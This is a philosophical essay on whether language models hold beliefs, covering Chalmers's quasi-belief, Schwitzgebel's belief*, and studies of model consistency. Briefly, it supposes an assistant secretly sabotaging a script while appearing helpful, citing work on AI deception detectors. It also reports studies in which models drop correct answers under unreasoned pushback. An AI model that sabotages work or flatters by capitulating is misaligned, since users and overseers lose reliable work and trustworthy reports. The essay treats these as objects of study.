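# Quasi-belief and other categories between belief and no belief in language models

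## Why look for something between belief and no belief?

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Some philosophers hold that these systems believe things in much the way people do, and others that they believe nothing at all. Several writers have proposed in-between categories, including quasi-belief, belief* and borderline belief. The disagreement matters in practice because people who work with these systems often need to say what a model "thinks".

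Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for a script that deletes old log files, and the script fails. A colleague reads it and says, "It thinks you're on Linux." This is a good diagnosis because it explains the commands in the script, predicts that the next script will fail in the same way, and suggests telling the chatbot that the machine runs Windows. A third person then objects that a language model can't think anything. The objection may well be right, but it doesn't help fix the script, and it changes the subject to the nature of mind.

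Robots raise the same difficulty. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel imagines a nurse's assistant robot that has left a patient's pills in a drawer. Someone moves the pills while the robot is away, and at pill time the robot goes to the old drawer. The pills' actual position doesn't explain this. The natural explanation is that the robot thinks they are still in the drawer, and Schwitzgebel expects people to find this way of talking practically unavoidable.

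### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each token that might come next. Given "To be or not to", it should give "be" a high probability.

Developers usually make a chatbot in two stages, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call pretraining and posttraining. In pretraining, they run the network over a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and repeatedly adjust its weights so that it better predicts the text that follows. The resulting program continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In posttraining, they train it further on sample exchanges, and then on people's rankings of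 its replies, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. The finished chatbot writes a reply by selecting a likely next token, adding it to the conversation so far, and repeating the calculation on the longer text. The weights normally stay fixed during use. If the programmer mentions Windows, the remark affects later replies because it is now part of the text that the network processes.

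Nothing in this description mentions belief. That settles little, since a description of neurons firing wouldn't mention it either.

### What beliefs do

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most people do. In everyday English, "I believe so" often signals doubt, and "I believe in it" signals faith. In philosophy, to believe something is just to take it to be the case, and most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, meaning a state directed at a claim that can be true or false. Hoping, fearing and wanting are also propositional attitudes, and a person can hope, fear or believe the same thing. Many philosophers distinguish belief from these other attitudes by its function.

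A belief ought to fit the world. If Ana believes the shop is open when it is shut, she has made a mistake. If she only wants it to be open, she may be disappointed, but she isn't mistaken. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". Beliefs also combine with desires to produce action, so no single behaviour identifies a given belief. A person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Beliefs support inference as well. If Ana believes that the shop never opens on Sundays and that it is open now, she will normally conclude that today isn't Sunday.

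Finally, beliefs persist until evidence changes them. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe them as fixed points in deliberation, which a person reasons from without reopening the question each time. They also note that religious and political convictions, and some delusions, appear to resist evidence, and that some theorists therefore put them in a different category from ordinary belief. So the list describes a typical belief, and it would be unfair to hold a machine to a stricter standard than people meet.

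Chatbots only partly fit this list. The one in the example wrote its script as though the machine ran Linux, and it should change its commands once it is told the machine runs Windows, much as a person would. But slightly rewording a question can change a chatbot's answer even when it has no new evidence, and if a person's opinions changed that easily, we would wonder whether they really held any.

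### Three theories of belief

What to conclude from that record depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have three main theories.

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal representation that plays a certain role in the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought, and writers in his tradition speak of a sentence being in a person's "belief box". Having a representation is not enough for belief. Fred Dretske, another representationalist, discussed marine bacteria whose internal magnets steer them down towards sediment and away from oxygen-rich water that would poison them. The magnets have the function of indicating a direction, but Dretske did not credit the bacteria with full beliefs, because they lack an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly through learning.

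On this theory, finding out whether a language model has beliefs requires looking inside it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) draw on an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without ever describing the board or the rules. The team then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity, to report whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When researchers altered the activity corresponding to a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board, so the model was evidently using the information. Othello is a tiny closed world, and Millière and Buckner call it more controversial whether full-scale language models track the real world in a comparable way. Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident,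 and find strong evidence that the models represent the world. They leave open whether the models have beliefs, because an inner state that doesn't steadily guide behaviour from one prompt to the next may not play the role of a belief.

Dispositionalists care much less about what is inside the head. For them, to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and (on some versions) feel as a believer of it does. Schwitzgebel, who defends a version of this view, gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. A person who believes this will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think a little less of a friend who wears them. He argues that there is nothing more to having the belief than such dispositions, just as there is nothing more to being an extravert than being disposed to act and react as extraverts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia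 gives the example of an alien named Rudolfo who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Most people would say that Rudolfo believes tax returns are due in April, without knowing anything about what goes on in his head.

Whether a language model has beliefs then depends on which dispositions count. If verbal ones are enough, a chatbot could have beliefs. If believing requires bodily action in a shared world, a robot might have beliefs but a chatbot that only handles text never could. Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise, so on his view a system with no experiences could be at most an in-between believer, however closely its behavior matched a believer's.

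Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that to believe something is to be best interpreted as believing it. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do: applying the laws of physics, assuming it will work as designed, or treating it as having beliefs and desires and expecting it to act sensibly on them. He called the last the intentional stance. On his view, a thing has beliefs if the intentional stance simply and fairly accurately captures patterns in its behavior that are hard to see in any other way, and having beliefs requires nothing more. He therefore accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs.

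Of the three theories, this one is the most favourable to language models. Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents (models that can edit files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails) are naturally described in terms of what they believe about the code and what they are trying to achieve. There is also some direct evidence that such descriptions work. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single underlying belief state would predict a model's various outputs. It predicted them poorly for early models, but highly capable models were coherent enough for it to predict their behaviour well. The paper allows that a sceptic can accept this result and still refuse to call the state a belief. The theory that would justify calling it a belief is also unpopular. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the philosopher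 David Chalmers's remark that most philosophers don't think interpretability of this sort is sufficient for belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the majority of philosophers of mind accept most of the representationalist picture, and more research is needed to tell whether language models have beliefs on that theory.

### Denial and full attribution

Some writers already argue against attributing beliefs to language models. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) cautions against applying "knows", "believes" and "thinks" to these systems, because the words encourage people to see them as more human-like than they are. *AI and World Models* (2026) goes further, arguing that a language model contains no beliefs and that its apparent intelligence lies in how humans interpret its output. People readily attribute minds to anything that converses with them, and some were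 already forming attachments to computers in the 1960s.

The strongest reason to deny that language models have beliefs comes from how developers make them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that developers train a model from start to finish to predict tokens, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they concern the statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, the chatbot that gave the failed script had no view about the programmer's machine, and at most had one about which commands tend to follow which words. The argument is serious because it also explains why models seem to have beliefs. People with beliefs wrote the training text, so a good enough continuation of it will read as though beliefs lay behind it.

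Millière and Buckner think this reasoning commits what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens because its pretraining rewarded token prediction. But models also go through posttraining, and the goal that shaped a system is not a full account of what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein add that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text, since a model that had learned some physics would be better at guessing the next word of a physics textbook. These replies seem right, but the denier is still right that a model's belief-like sentences alone are weak evidence of belief, because training would have produced them whether or not the model had beliefs.

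At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. They start from what any user can observe. When a user asks for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers correctly. When a user tells it that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, it acknowledges the mistake and updates its response. Cappelen and Dever then add links between mental features. They argue that anything that reliably and correctly answers a range of questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. They make similar links from answering to acting, and from acting to having intentions and goals.

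The argument's main strength is that people reason this way about one another every day, without brain scans or a theory of belief. A chatbot's mistakes don't refute it, because children also invent things, give irrelevant answers and cry over what imaginary friends tell them, and people don't conclude from this that children have no minds.

The argument depends mainly on its opening observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. Someone who denies that ChatGPT has beliefs will say that it only produces text that its users can use as an answer, and that describing it as understanding and answering already grants most of what is in dispute. Cappelen and Dever expect this objection and spend several chapters on it. But a reader who accepts that ChatGPT knows that Paris is the capital of France will find it awkward to deny that it believes this, though a few philosophers hold that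 knowledge doesn't require belief.

### The ground in between

One can take a moderate position and still use the word "belief". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, find no conclusive argument against attributing mental states to language models. They would allow talk of a model's beliefs and desires, understood as states that don't require much of the thing that has them, much as people speak of what an animal wants without supposing that it wants things exactly as humans do. They are far more cautious about attributing consciousness.

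Other writers prefer to replace or qualify the word "belief", because using it brings in the unresolved dispute between the three theories. Even for humans, a plain yes or no is sometimes a poor answer to whether someone believes something. A small child may say "Daddy is a doctor" with little idea of what a doctor is, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested that at some stage of learning, the child is best described as half believing it. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, yet may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing person.

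The proposals for language models fall into four groups.

- A neutral placeholder: Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to models, meaning that their behaviour is interpretable as that of a believer, whether or not they really believe.
- A thinner state that has to meet fewer conditions: Schwitzgebel's belief* (said "belief-star") keeps a believer's behavioural and cognitive dispositions and drops any claim about consciousness, while Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set conditions for calling an internal representation "belief-like".
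- A borderline or partial case of belief: it is neither quite right to say that the model believes the claim nor quite right to deny it, as with the child and the doctor.
- A state of a new kind: Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that researchers may need to devise "generalised" propositional attitudes for AI systems, which could go beyond familiar categories such as belief and desire.

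## What does it mean to say that a model quasi-believes something?

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system quasi-believes something when it is "behaviorally interpretable" as believing it under "an appropriate interpretation scheme". He defines quasi-desire in the same way and calls the approach quasi-interpretivism. With this vocabulary, someone fixing a script can say that a chatbot quasi-believes the machine runs Linux without starting an argument about whether chatbots have minds.

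### Behaviour, and a stipulated word

The word "behaviorally" limits the evidence to what a system does and, presumably, what it would do in other circumstances. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers contrasts two versions of radical interpretation, the project of working out from scratch what someone believes, wants and means. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, while David Lewis's has every physical fact about the person, including facts about the brain. Quasi-belief is like Davidson's version in depending only on behaviour. Two systems that would behave alike in all circumstances therefore have the same quasi-beliefs, even if one is a neural network and the other looks up its answers in an impossibly large table.

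Interpretationists offer the same definition as an account of what belief is, while Chalmers offers it only as the meaning of a new word. Something that fits the definition but plainly believes nothing would be a counterexample to the interpretationist account. It would not be a counterexample to Chalmers, because he does not claim that everything that fits the definition has beliefs. One can still ask whether language models fit the definition and whether the word is worth having.

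Quasi-belief doesn't exclude belief. Most readers believe that Paris is in France, and they also quasi-believe it, because anyone who watched them book a train there would interpret them as believing it. Chalmers's abstract for a 2026 lecture accordingly describes language models as "at least quasi-agents". An interpretationist will hold that whatever quasi-believes something also believes it. A representationalist will want to examine the system's internal states before agreeing, and Schwitzgebel will want to know about feelings. All of them can still agree that the chatbot quasi-believes the machine runs Linux.

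Dennett proposed much the same idea half a century earlier. By 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex even for their designers to predict from the program. An opponent did better by working out the most rational move, given the computer's goals and its information about the board. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett 1971) calls anything that people can predict in this way an intentional system, without claiming that such systems really have beliefs. The predictions are the same whether a player speaks of the computer's beliefs, its "belief-analogues" or its "Intentional whatnots". Dennett later held that belief requires nothing more than this sort of predictability. Chalmers uses the same method to attribute quasi-beliefs but does not adopt Dennett's theory of belief.

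The word "quasi-belief" also has an older, unrelated use. The philosopher François Recanati, discussing the anthropologist Dan Sperber's work, used it for beliefs that a person only half understands. A pupil may accept on a teacher's word that space is curved without understanding much of what that means. On Sperber's analysis, the pupil believes that the sentence is true but does not plainly believe that space is curved, because what the pupil has in mind is not a complete claim. Recanati denied both that the pupil's representation has an indeterminate meaning and that quasi-belief is a separate attitude from belief. A quasi-believer in this older sense has ordinary beliefs but understands a particular sentence poorly, whereas Chalmers's sense has nothing to do with poor understanding.

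### The assistant that quasi-believes in Linux

Suppose the script that failed on the programmer's Windows machine looked in /var/log, a directory found on Linux and Mac machines, and then restarted a service with systemctl, a command found on most Linux systems but not on Windows or Mac machines. The colleague says that the coding assistant that wrote the script quasi-believes that the machine runs Linux and quasi-desires that the programmer end up with working code.

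We can't predict anything from either state alone. Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects them with the belief-desire-action principle. Roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. The script would have worked on a Linux machine, so ascribing both states explains the script and why it failed.

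The quasi-belief and quasi-desire also let us predict what the assistant will do next. If the programmer asks for the script to run every night, the assistant should suggest cron, a standard scheduler on Linux, and not the Windows Task Scheduler. If the programmer asks which system the instructions are for, it should answer Linux. If the programmer pastes in the error message and mentions Windows, it should rewrite the script for Windows, because its quasi-belief will have changed while its quasi-desire stays the same. If the programmer asks for a version for a colleague's Windows laptop, it should write one, then go back to Linux commands when the conversation returns to the programmer's own machine. A system with a blind habit of writing Linux commands would not switch in either case.

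These predictions hold only other things being equal. For example, the assistant might make a mistake, or a safety rule might stop it from deleting files. Chalmers includes the same qualification when he describes a model that quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can.

The colleague could also be wrong. The assistant may have written Linux commands only because most of the log-cleaning scripts in its training text were for Linux. If so, when the programmer asks which system it had in mind, it might reply that nobody has told it and ask. The better interpretation would then be that the assistant had a default and no quasi-belief about this machine. We can't tell which interpretation is right from one script. To say that the assistant has a quasi-belief is to make a hypothesis about how it would answer a range of questions, and some of its answers could count against that hypothesis.

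The questions that the ascription leaves open are mostly ones philosophers argue about. It leaves open whether anything inside the network represents the programmer's operating system. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user mentions a piece of personal information and the model refers to it later. A representationalist would still look for a representation with that content that plays a part in the processing. The colleague's remark also doesn't settle whether there is anything it is like to be the assistant, or exactly what has the quasi-belief. Chalmers proposes that the thread of a particular conversation has it.

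Whether a model quasi-believes something doesn't depend on where its behaviour came from either. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, point out that when an animal shows signs of pain, nobody supposes that it learned them by imitating creatures in pain. A language model did learn its ways of talking by imitating people, so imitation is a rival explanation of any sign that it has a mind. This is a good reason for caution about genuine belief but no reason to deny quasi-belief, because an assistant that learned to write like a Linux user by imitating Linux users is just as interpretable as one that learned some other way. The denier's argument that developers train models only to predict tokens therefore doesn't undermine the colleague's diagnosis.

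### What makes an interpretation scheme appropriate

An interpretation scheme is a set of rules for getting from behaviour to beliefs and desires, and back again. Chalmers requires an appropriate scheme but doesn't say which schemes qualify, so much of the definition's content depends on how strictly one reads "appropriate".

Ascribing quasi-beliefs to a model requires assuming that it has some good sense. Dennett argued that ascribing beliefs to something doesn't help an interpreter predict its behavior unless the interpreter also assumes that it believes what follows from them. Otherwise the interpreter can't rule out that it will do something utterly stupid. If the assistant quasi-believes that the machine runs Linux and that no Linux machine has the Windows Task Scheduler, the interpreter must expect it not to recommend the Task Scheduler. Dennett observed that when such a prediction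 fails, people first revise their view of what the other party knows or wants ("he must not have heard"), and give up the assumption of rationality only in extreme cases.

Beckmann and Butlin report a fuller standard from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a good interpretation predicts accurately, has considerable predictive power, is tractable to use, and attributes a coherent and relatively simple set of beliefs and desires.

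*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* shows more precisely why simplicity is on the list. The experimenters gave a model a case, such as a patient's medical details, along with 16 differently worded requests. Some asked how likely the patient was to have chronic kidney disease, while others asked whether to order a test or take a bet on the disease at stated odds. The experimenters then tried to account for all the answers with a single number, z, between 0 and 1, representing the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease.

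If the rules connecting z to the answers can be anything at all, this is too easy. Suppose that all 16 answers are yes or no. Write them out as a string of ones and zeros, put a decimal point in front, and the resulting number "explains" every answer perfectly. It would do so for a model that answered at random, and calling it a belief would be absurd. The experimenters therefore restricted the rules. For a yes-or-no decision j, they required

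logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z),

where aⱼ = 1 means answering yes, and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of the odds, x/(1 − x). The numbers α and β are fixed for each kind of decision and don't vary from patient to patient. With a positive β, a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely, so z can't smuggle in the answers digit by digit.

The model becomes more likely to say yes than no when logit(z) = −α/β. Suppose that for ordering a kidney test, this happens at z = 1/3. An ideal decision-maker would use that threshold if missing a case were twice as bad as ordering a needless test. In Chalmers's vocabulary, z is then a degree of quasi-belief, and the threshold reflects a stronger quasi-desire to avoid missed cases than to avoid needless tests.

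The experimenters inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict others. They scored the predictions by how often they ranked cases in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on the medical cases, a social deduction game and forecasts of social science experiments. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve instead of the formula, did not detectably improve the predictions. This suggests that the simple scheme wasn't missing a more complex pattern in the answers. But all of these tasks involved decisions about a single yes-or-no fact, unlike most of what people ask of chatbots.

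### Are quasi-beliefs too cheap?

A generous interpretation scheme will attribute quasi-beliefs to some very simple machines. Chalmers accepts this and considers quasi-beliefs easy to have. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which people can interpret as believing that the apartment occupies a certain space and desiring to traverse it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, he finds it plausible that even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, but not that it has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

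Cases like the vacuum cleaner are a problem for interpretationists. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that their view ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. This objection doesn't apply to quasi-interpretivism, because a quasi-belief need not be a mental state, so the vacuum cleaner can have one without having a mind.

Congdon accepts that the terms are useful, but he has a different objection, which is that they also apply to much simpler systems than the ones people want to understand. He gives the example of ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that picked out keywords in what a person typed and turned them into questions. Someone could say that ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about the person it was talking to. Yet to Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model feels like one of quality rather than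 degree, and he thinks the quasi- vocabulary doesn't capture it.

An obvious reply is that language models have far more quasi-beliefs than ELIZA, and far better connected ones. One way to assess this reply is to work out, as with the Linux script, what the quasi-desire that Congdon suggests for ELIZA would predict. Something that wanted to know more about a person would put their answers together. If the person claimed to be an only child and then complained about a brother, it would be puzzled or ask for an explanation. ELIZA would just ask another question about the family. Chandaria and colleagues, discussing behavioural tests for consciousness, ask for a similar connection between what a system reports and what it does next. For example, a system that says it finds something confusing ought to ask for clarification, hedge, or make more mistakes. By this standard, ELIZA's show of interest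 gives very little basis for attributing a quasi-desire to it.

ELIZA's keyword rules also explain its replies better than beliefs would. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) compares two explanations of why someone buys a cup of coffee. One cites a desire for coffee and a belief that buying it is the best way to get some. The other describes the person's cells, which is vastly more complex and not accurate enough to make up for it. ELIZA's rules, by contrast, are few and predict every reply exactly. A thermostat's behaviour can likewise be described in a sentence without mentioning beliefs. The vacuum cleaner is a less clear case, because its program may be long, while "it thinks the sofa is still there" is short and usually right. For a language model, the full calculation runs through a huge number of weights, and no colleague could use it to explain why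 a script failed.

A strict reader of "appropriate" could deny that ELIZA has the quasi-desire, because the interpretation doesn't help explain or predict its behavior. Chalmers's treatment of the vacuum cleaner suggests a looser standard. Even by that standard, the gap between ELIZA and a modern model is large and measurable. The weaker language models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* show that a system can produce fluent text without being predictable by its beliefs.

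Whether this satisfies Congdon depends on what he thinks is missing. If he wants to capture a modern model's ability to draw a conclusion from two things a user said, on a subject nobody programmed it to discuss, then richness of quasi-belief does that. The difference could even be called qualitative, since a longer list of keywords wouldn't let ELIZA do the same. But Congdon also holds that philosophers must eventually determine whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one, and richness can't settle that. Chandaria and colleagues similarly say that behaviour can establish that a system is a "quasi-subject", but not whether its quasi-beliefs are genuine. They treat this as a reason to examine the system's internal workings, unless one already thinks that belief is only a matter of behaviour.

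It seems fair for the term "quasi-belief" to leave open whether a model really believes anything, because a term that settled the question by definition would be no use to people who disagree about the answer. But this also means that very little follows from a quasi-desire alone. Even a vacuum cleaner quasi-desires to finish the floor, so a model's quasi-desire to continue a conversation doesn't show that ending it would be wrong without a further premise.

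### Which quasi-belief is it?

Even when everyone agrees that a system has quasi-beliefs, its behaviour may not determine which ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a man who arrives at the office without his keycard and says that he left it at home. Many claims could describe his belief, such as that he left it on the bed or that he left it in the bedroom, and there may be no deeper fact about exactly which of them he believes. Similarly, if the assistant's script had contained only commands that Macs share with Linux, "it thinks you're on Linux" and "it thinks you're on a Mac or Linux" would have fitted equally well. The systemctl command suggests Linux, but leaves open whether the assistant quasi-believes that the machine runs a particular version of it.

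This indeterminacy is usually harmless, since the programmer knows what to say next under either description. A more troubling kind arises because different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour. The failed script also fits an assistant that correctly quasi-believed the machine ran Windows and quasi-desired that the script fail. People know roughly what a dog wants, so they can tell from its behaviour whether it has noticed unattended food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that researchers studying AI systems are often unsure of the systems' goals as well as their beliefs, and so must try to infer both from actions alone.

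More evidence helps but doesn't settle the question. If the assistant is told about Windows and then writes a script that works, the hypothesis that it sabotaged the first script becomes less plausible. The hypothesis can survive if we add that the assistant also quasi-desires to seem helpful and had some reason to sabotage only the first script. After twenty working scripts, it needs many such additions, and a scheme that favours simpler explanations will reject it. Dennett admitted that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on one another in a circle. For living creatures, he anchored them in the needs of survival, the regularities of behaviour and the assumption that natural selection had designed the creature well. A developer's training for helpfulness might provide a comparable but weaker anchor for a language model, because an interpreter may want to find out whether that training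 succeeded.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies a general worry from Quine and Davidson to Chalmers's proposal for "thought logging", a system that would record a model's attitudes over time. The worry is that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. If so, there may be no unique sequence of attitudes to record, and the log will partly reflect choices the interpreter made beforehand. The paper suggests either rejecting interpretivism or justifying stricter constraints. Rejecting interpretivism doesn't solve the problem for someone who uses "quasi-belief". Chalmers already doesn't adopt it as a theory of belief, but his definition of quasi-belief still relies on interpretation to determine what a system quasi-believes, so the problem remains.

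The formula for the kidney tests shows that fairly strict constraints can work, as it rules out the trick with the digits and still predicts capable models' answers well. But the experimenters chose the claim in advance. The fit shows that something like a degree of belief about kidney disease organises the answers, but it is also compatible with a degree of belief that a doctor would diagnose kidney disease, if the two would produce the same answers.

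Chalmers's wording also leaves it unclear what follows when two appropriate interpretation schemes disagree. If one scheme is enough to ascribe a quasi-belief, the assistant might quasi-believe both that the machine runs Linux and that it runs Windows, and ascribing quasi-beliefs would help little in predicting what it does. It seems better to count only what all the appropriate schemes agree on. The assistant would then have quasi-believed that the machine accepts the commands in its script, but whether it quasi-believed that the machine runs Linux would depend on its answers to further questions. This loses little of practical value, because nobody fixing a script would rely on an ascription that an equally good interpretation contradicts.

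Behaviour may not settle the content of a quasi-belief as precisely as someone wants. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers notes that theories which fix a state's content by how a system uses it often leave many indeterminacies. He adds that theorists increasingly combine use with information, meaning what in the world the state correlates with. To apply that to the assistant, researchers would have to find a state inside the network and check whether it varies with the programmer's operating system. They could do this, but such evidence falls outside a definition that mentions only behaviour.

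## What other stand-ins for belief have been defined?

Chalmers doesn't specify how steadily a system must behave to have a quasi-belief, or what must happen inside it. Schwitzgebel's belief* requires a fairly steady pattern of behaviour, and Thormann's g-belief requires internal states that play a certain role. As a result, a machine sometimes meets one of these definitions but not another.

### Belief without the feelings

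Schwitzgebel needs a new word because, on his theory of belief, believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences. His argument for including these experiences starts from why we care what other people believe. If you want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees because you are choosing her birthday present, her behaviour is mostly what matters. But if your new boyfriend wears them, you may also want to know what she is silently thinking about him.

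He also asks what people would say about someone who refuses to wear plaid dungarees and calls them hideous, but is privately delighted whenever she sees a pair. Most people would hesitate to say she believes they are hideous. If she had no conscious experiences at all, he expects people would disagree about whether she believes it. He therefore counts a system without conscious experience as an in-between believer at best.

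On this theory, nobody can say whether a chatbot really believes anything without knowing whether it is conscious. Most scientists now think that AI systems aren't meaningfully conscious, but Schwitzgebel expects this consensus to break down. He thinks experts will then disagree for a long time, because any test for machine consciousness will rest on assumptions that some of them reasonably reject. In the meantime, people will still have practical reasons to ask what an AI system knows, as when a nurse needs to find out whether a robot knows where the pills are.

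Schwitzgebel therefore defines belief* as follows: a system believes* something if and only if it has the behavioural dispositions of a believer, plus the cognitive dispositions that can be spelled out in terms of behaviour. A cognitive disposition is a tendency to enter another mental state. For example, someone who believes that the shop is shut on Sundays, and learns that today is Sunday, will tend to form the belief that it is shut today. That new belief is itself a set of tendencies, such as a tendency not to walk to the shop. The definition therefore describes a network of states, each defined by its links to the others and to behaviour. In humans the network also includes experiences, which Schwitzgebel leaves out of belief*.

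He doesn't require the system to have any particular internal structure. To show why, he imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who act, think and feel alike about plaid dungarees but whose minds are built differently. Someone might insist that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous while Jordan only "schmelieves" it. People would then want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and they would use that word most. Belief* similarly names what a person and a possibly unfeeling robot have in common when both go to the wrong drawer for the pills.

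### Five conditions

A language model that only handles text can't walk to a drawer, so its relevant behaviour is what it writes. Schwitzgebel suggests that such a model believes* a claim, P, if it meets roughly these conditions:

- When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently answers with P or something to the same effect.
- It frequently does so when P bears on some other question that it is answering.
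- It rarely denies P, says that it doesn't know, or denies anything that obviously follows from P and its other beliefs*.
- When P and its other beliefs* together imply a further claim, Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly writes Q or enters a state that makes it readier to write Q later.
- All of this is relatively stable unless new evidence against P comes up.

A chatbot that believes* that Paris is the capital of France will say "Paris" when asked for the capital. If a tourist wants to spend a weekend in France but avoid the capital, it will suggest Lyon or Nice. If she asks whether the capital is on the Seine, it will say yes, provided it also believes* that Paris is on the Seine. And if she insists that the capital is Nice, it will politely disagree.

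Two of the conditions mention the model's other beliefs*, so a researcher has to test a cluster of related claims together. The conditions are also vague, because they use "consistently", "frequently" and "relatively" without giving numbers. Schwitzgebel intends this vagueness and compares belief* with personality traits. "Extravert" is a useful word even though nobody can say how many parties a person must enjoy to be one. Schwitzgebel also warns against setting too strict a standard, since people are inconsistent too, and says the ascription need only be good enough for the purpose at hand.

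He thinks large language models do very well on facts as widely known as the capital of France. He contrasts these with a chemistry question that asks which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The answer is cobalt, which comes after iron.

*Large Language Models are Interestingly Bad with the Periodic Table* (2023) reproduces a November 2023 exchange in which GPT-4 gave two different wrong answers to this question in a row, one of them iron. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel put the question to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes got it right. One of its replies began by naming iron and giving it the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. The final answer is correct, but it contradicts the first, and the reply didn't acknowledge that its own list ruled out iron. If the model had believed* all along that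 cobalt was the answer, it would hardly have started with iron.

His other example of inconsistent behaviour is a question about whether waffles are better than eggs. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes declined to choose unless pressed. He says it probably has no belief* on the matter. This seems right, but the case differs from the one with manganese. Plenty of people have no settled view about waffles and eggs and would answer differently on another morning. Lacking a belief* here isn't a mistake, whereas a system that can't keep track of where cobalt is has got something wrong.

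### Do newer models still fail?

The manganese question is probably too easy for the best models of late 2026, although nobody seems to have published a rerun of it. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, some newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 38 tasks. They classed a task about the periodic elements as standard rather than hard.

Belief* requires more than answering "cobalt". The model should also say, in separate conversations, that manganese is two places to the left of cobalt and that iron is between them. There is some general evidence that capable models' answers are consistent in this way. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a single degree of belief predicted both what such models said about a fact and what they decided based on it.

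The evidence is worse for the condition about stability. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined what happens when a user challenges a model's answer without giving a reason. These challenges made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones. If the models had been usefully rechecking their answers, as a person might sensibly do when asked "Are you sure?", some of the wrong answers should have become right. They seem to have been responding to the challenge itself. A challenge without a reason isn't evidence, so a model that gives up an answer because of one didn't believe* it, or at least not firmly.

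*Who Flips?* (2026) asked seven leading models exam questions on a wide range of subjects, then showed them arguments for a different answer. The researchers removed any social pressure, so the models had only the argument to respond to. On average, the models changed their answers about half the time, but the rates for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%. The rate depended far more on which model was challenged than on which model had written the argument.

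A model can reasonably change its answer after hearing an argument, since the argument may supply a reason. But a model that changes its answer 97.3% of the time is hardly weighing the arguments, and it would be odd to credit it with beliefs* about exam topics. The model that changes its answer 17.5% of the time might well have them. So whether current models have beliefs* has to be asked one model at a time.

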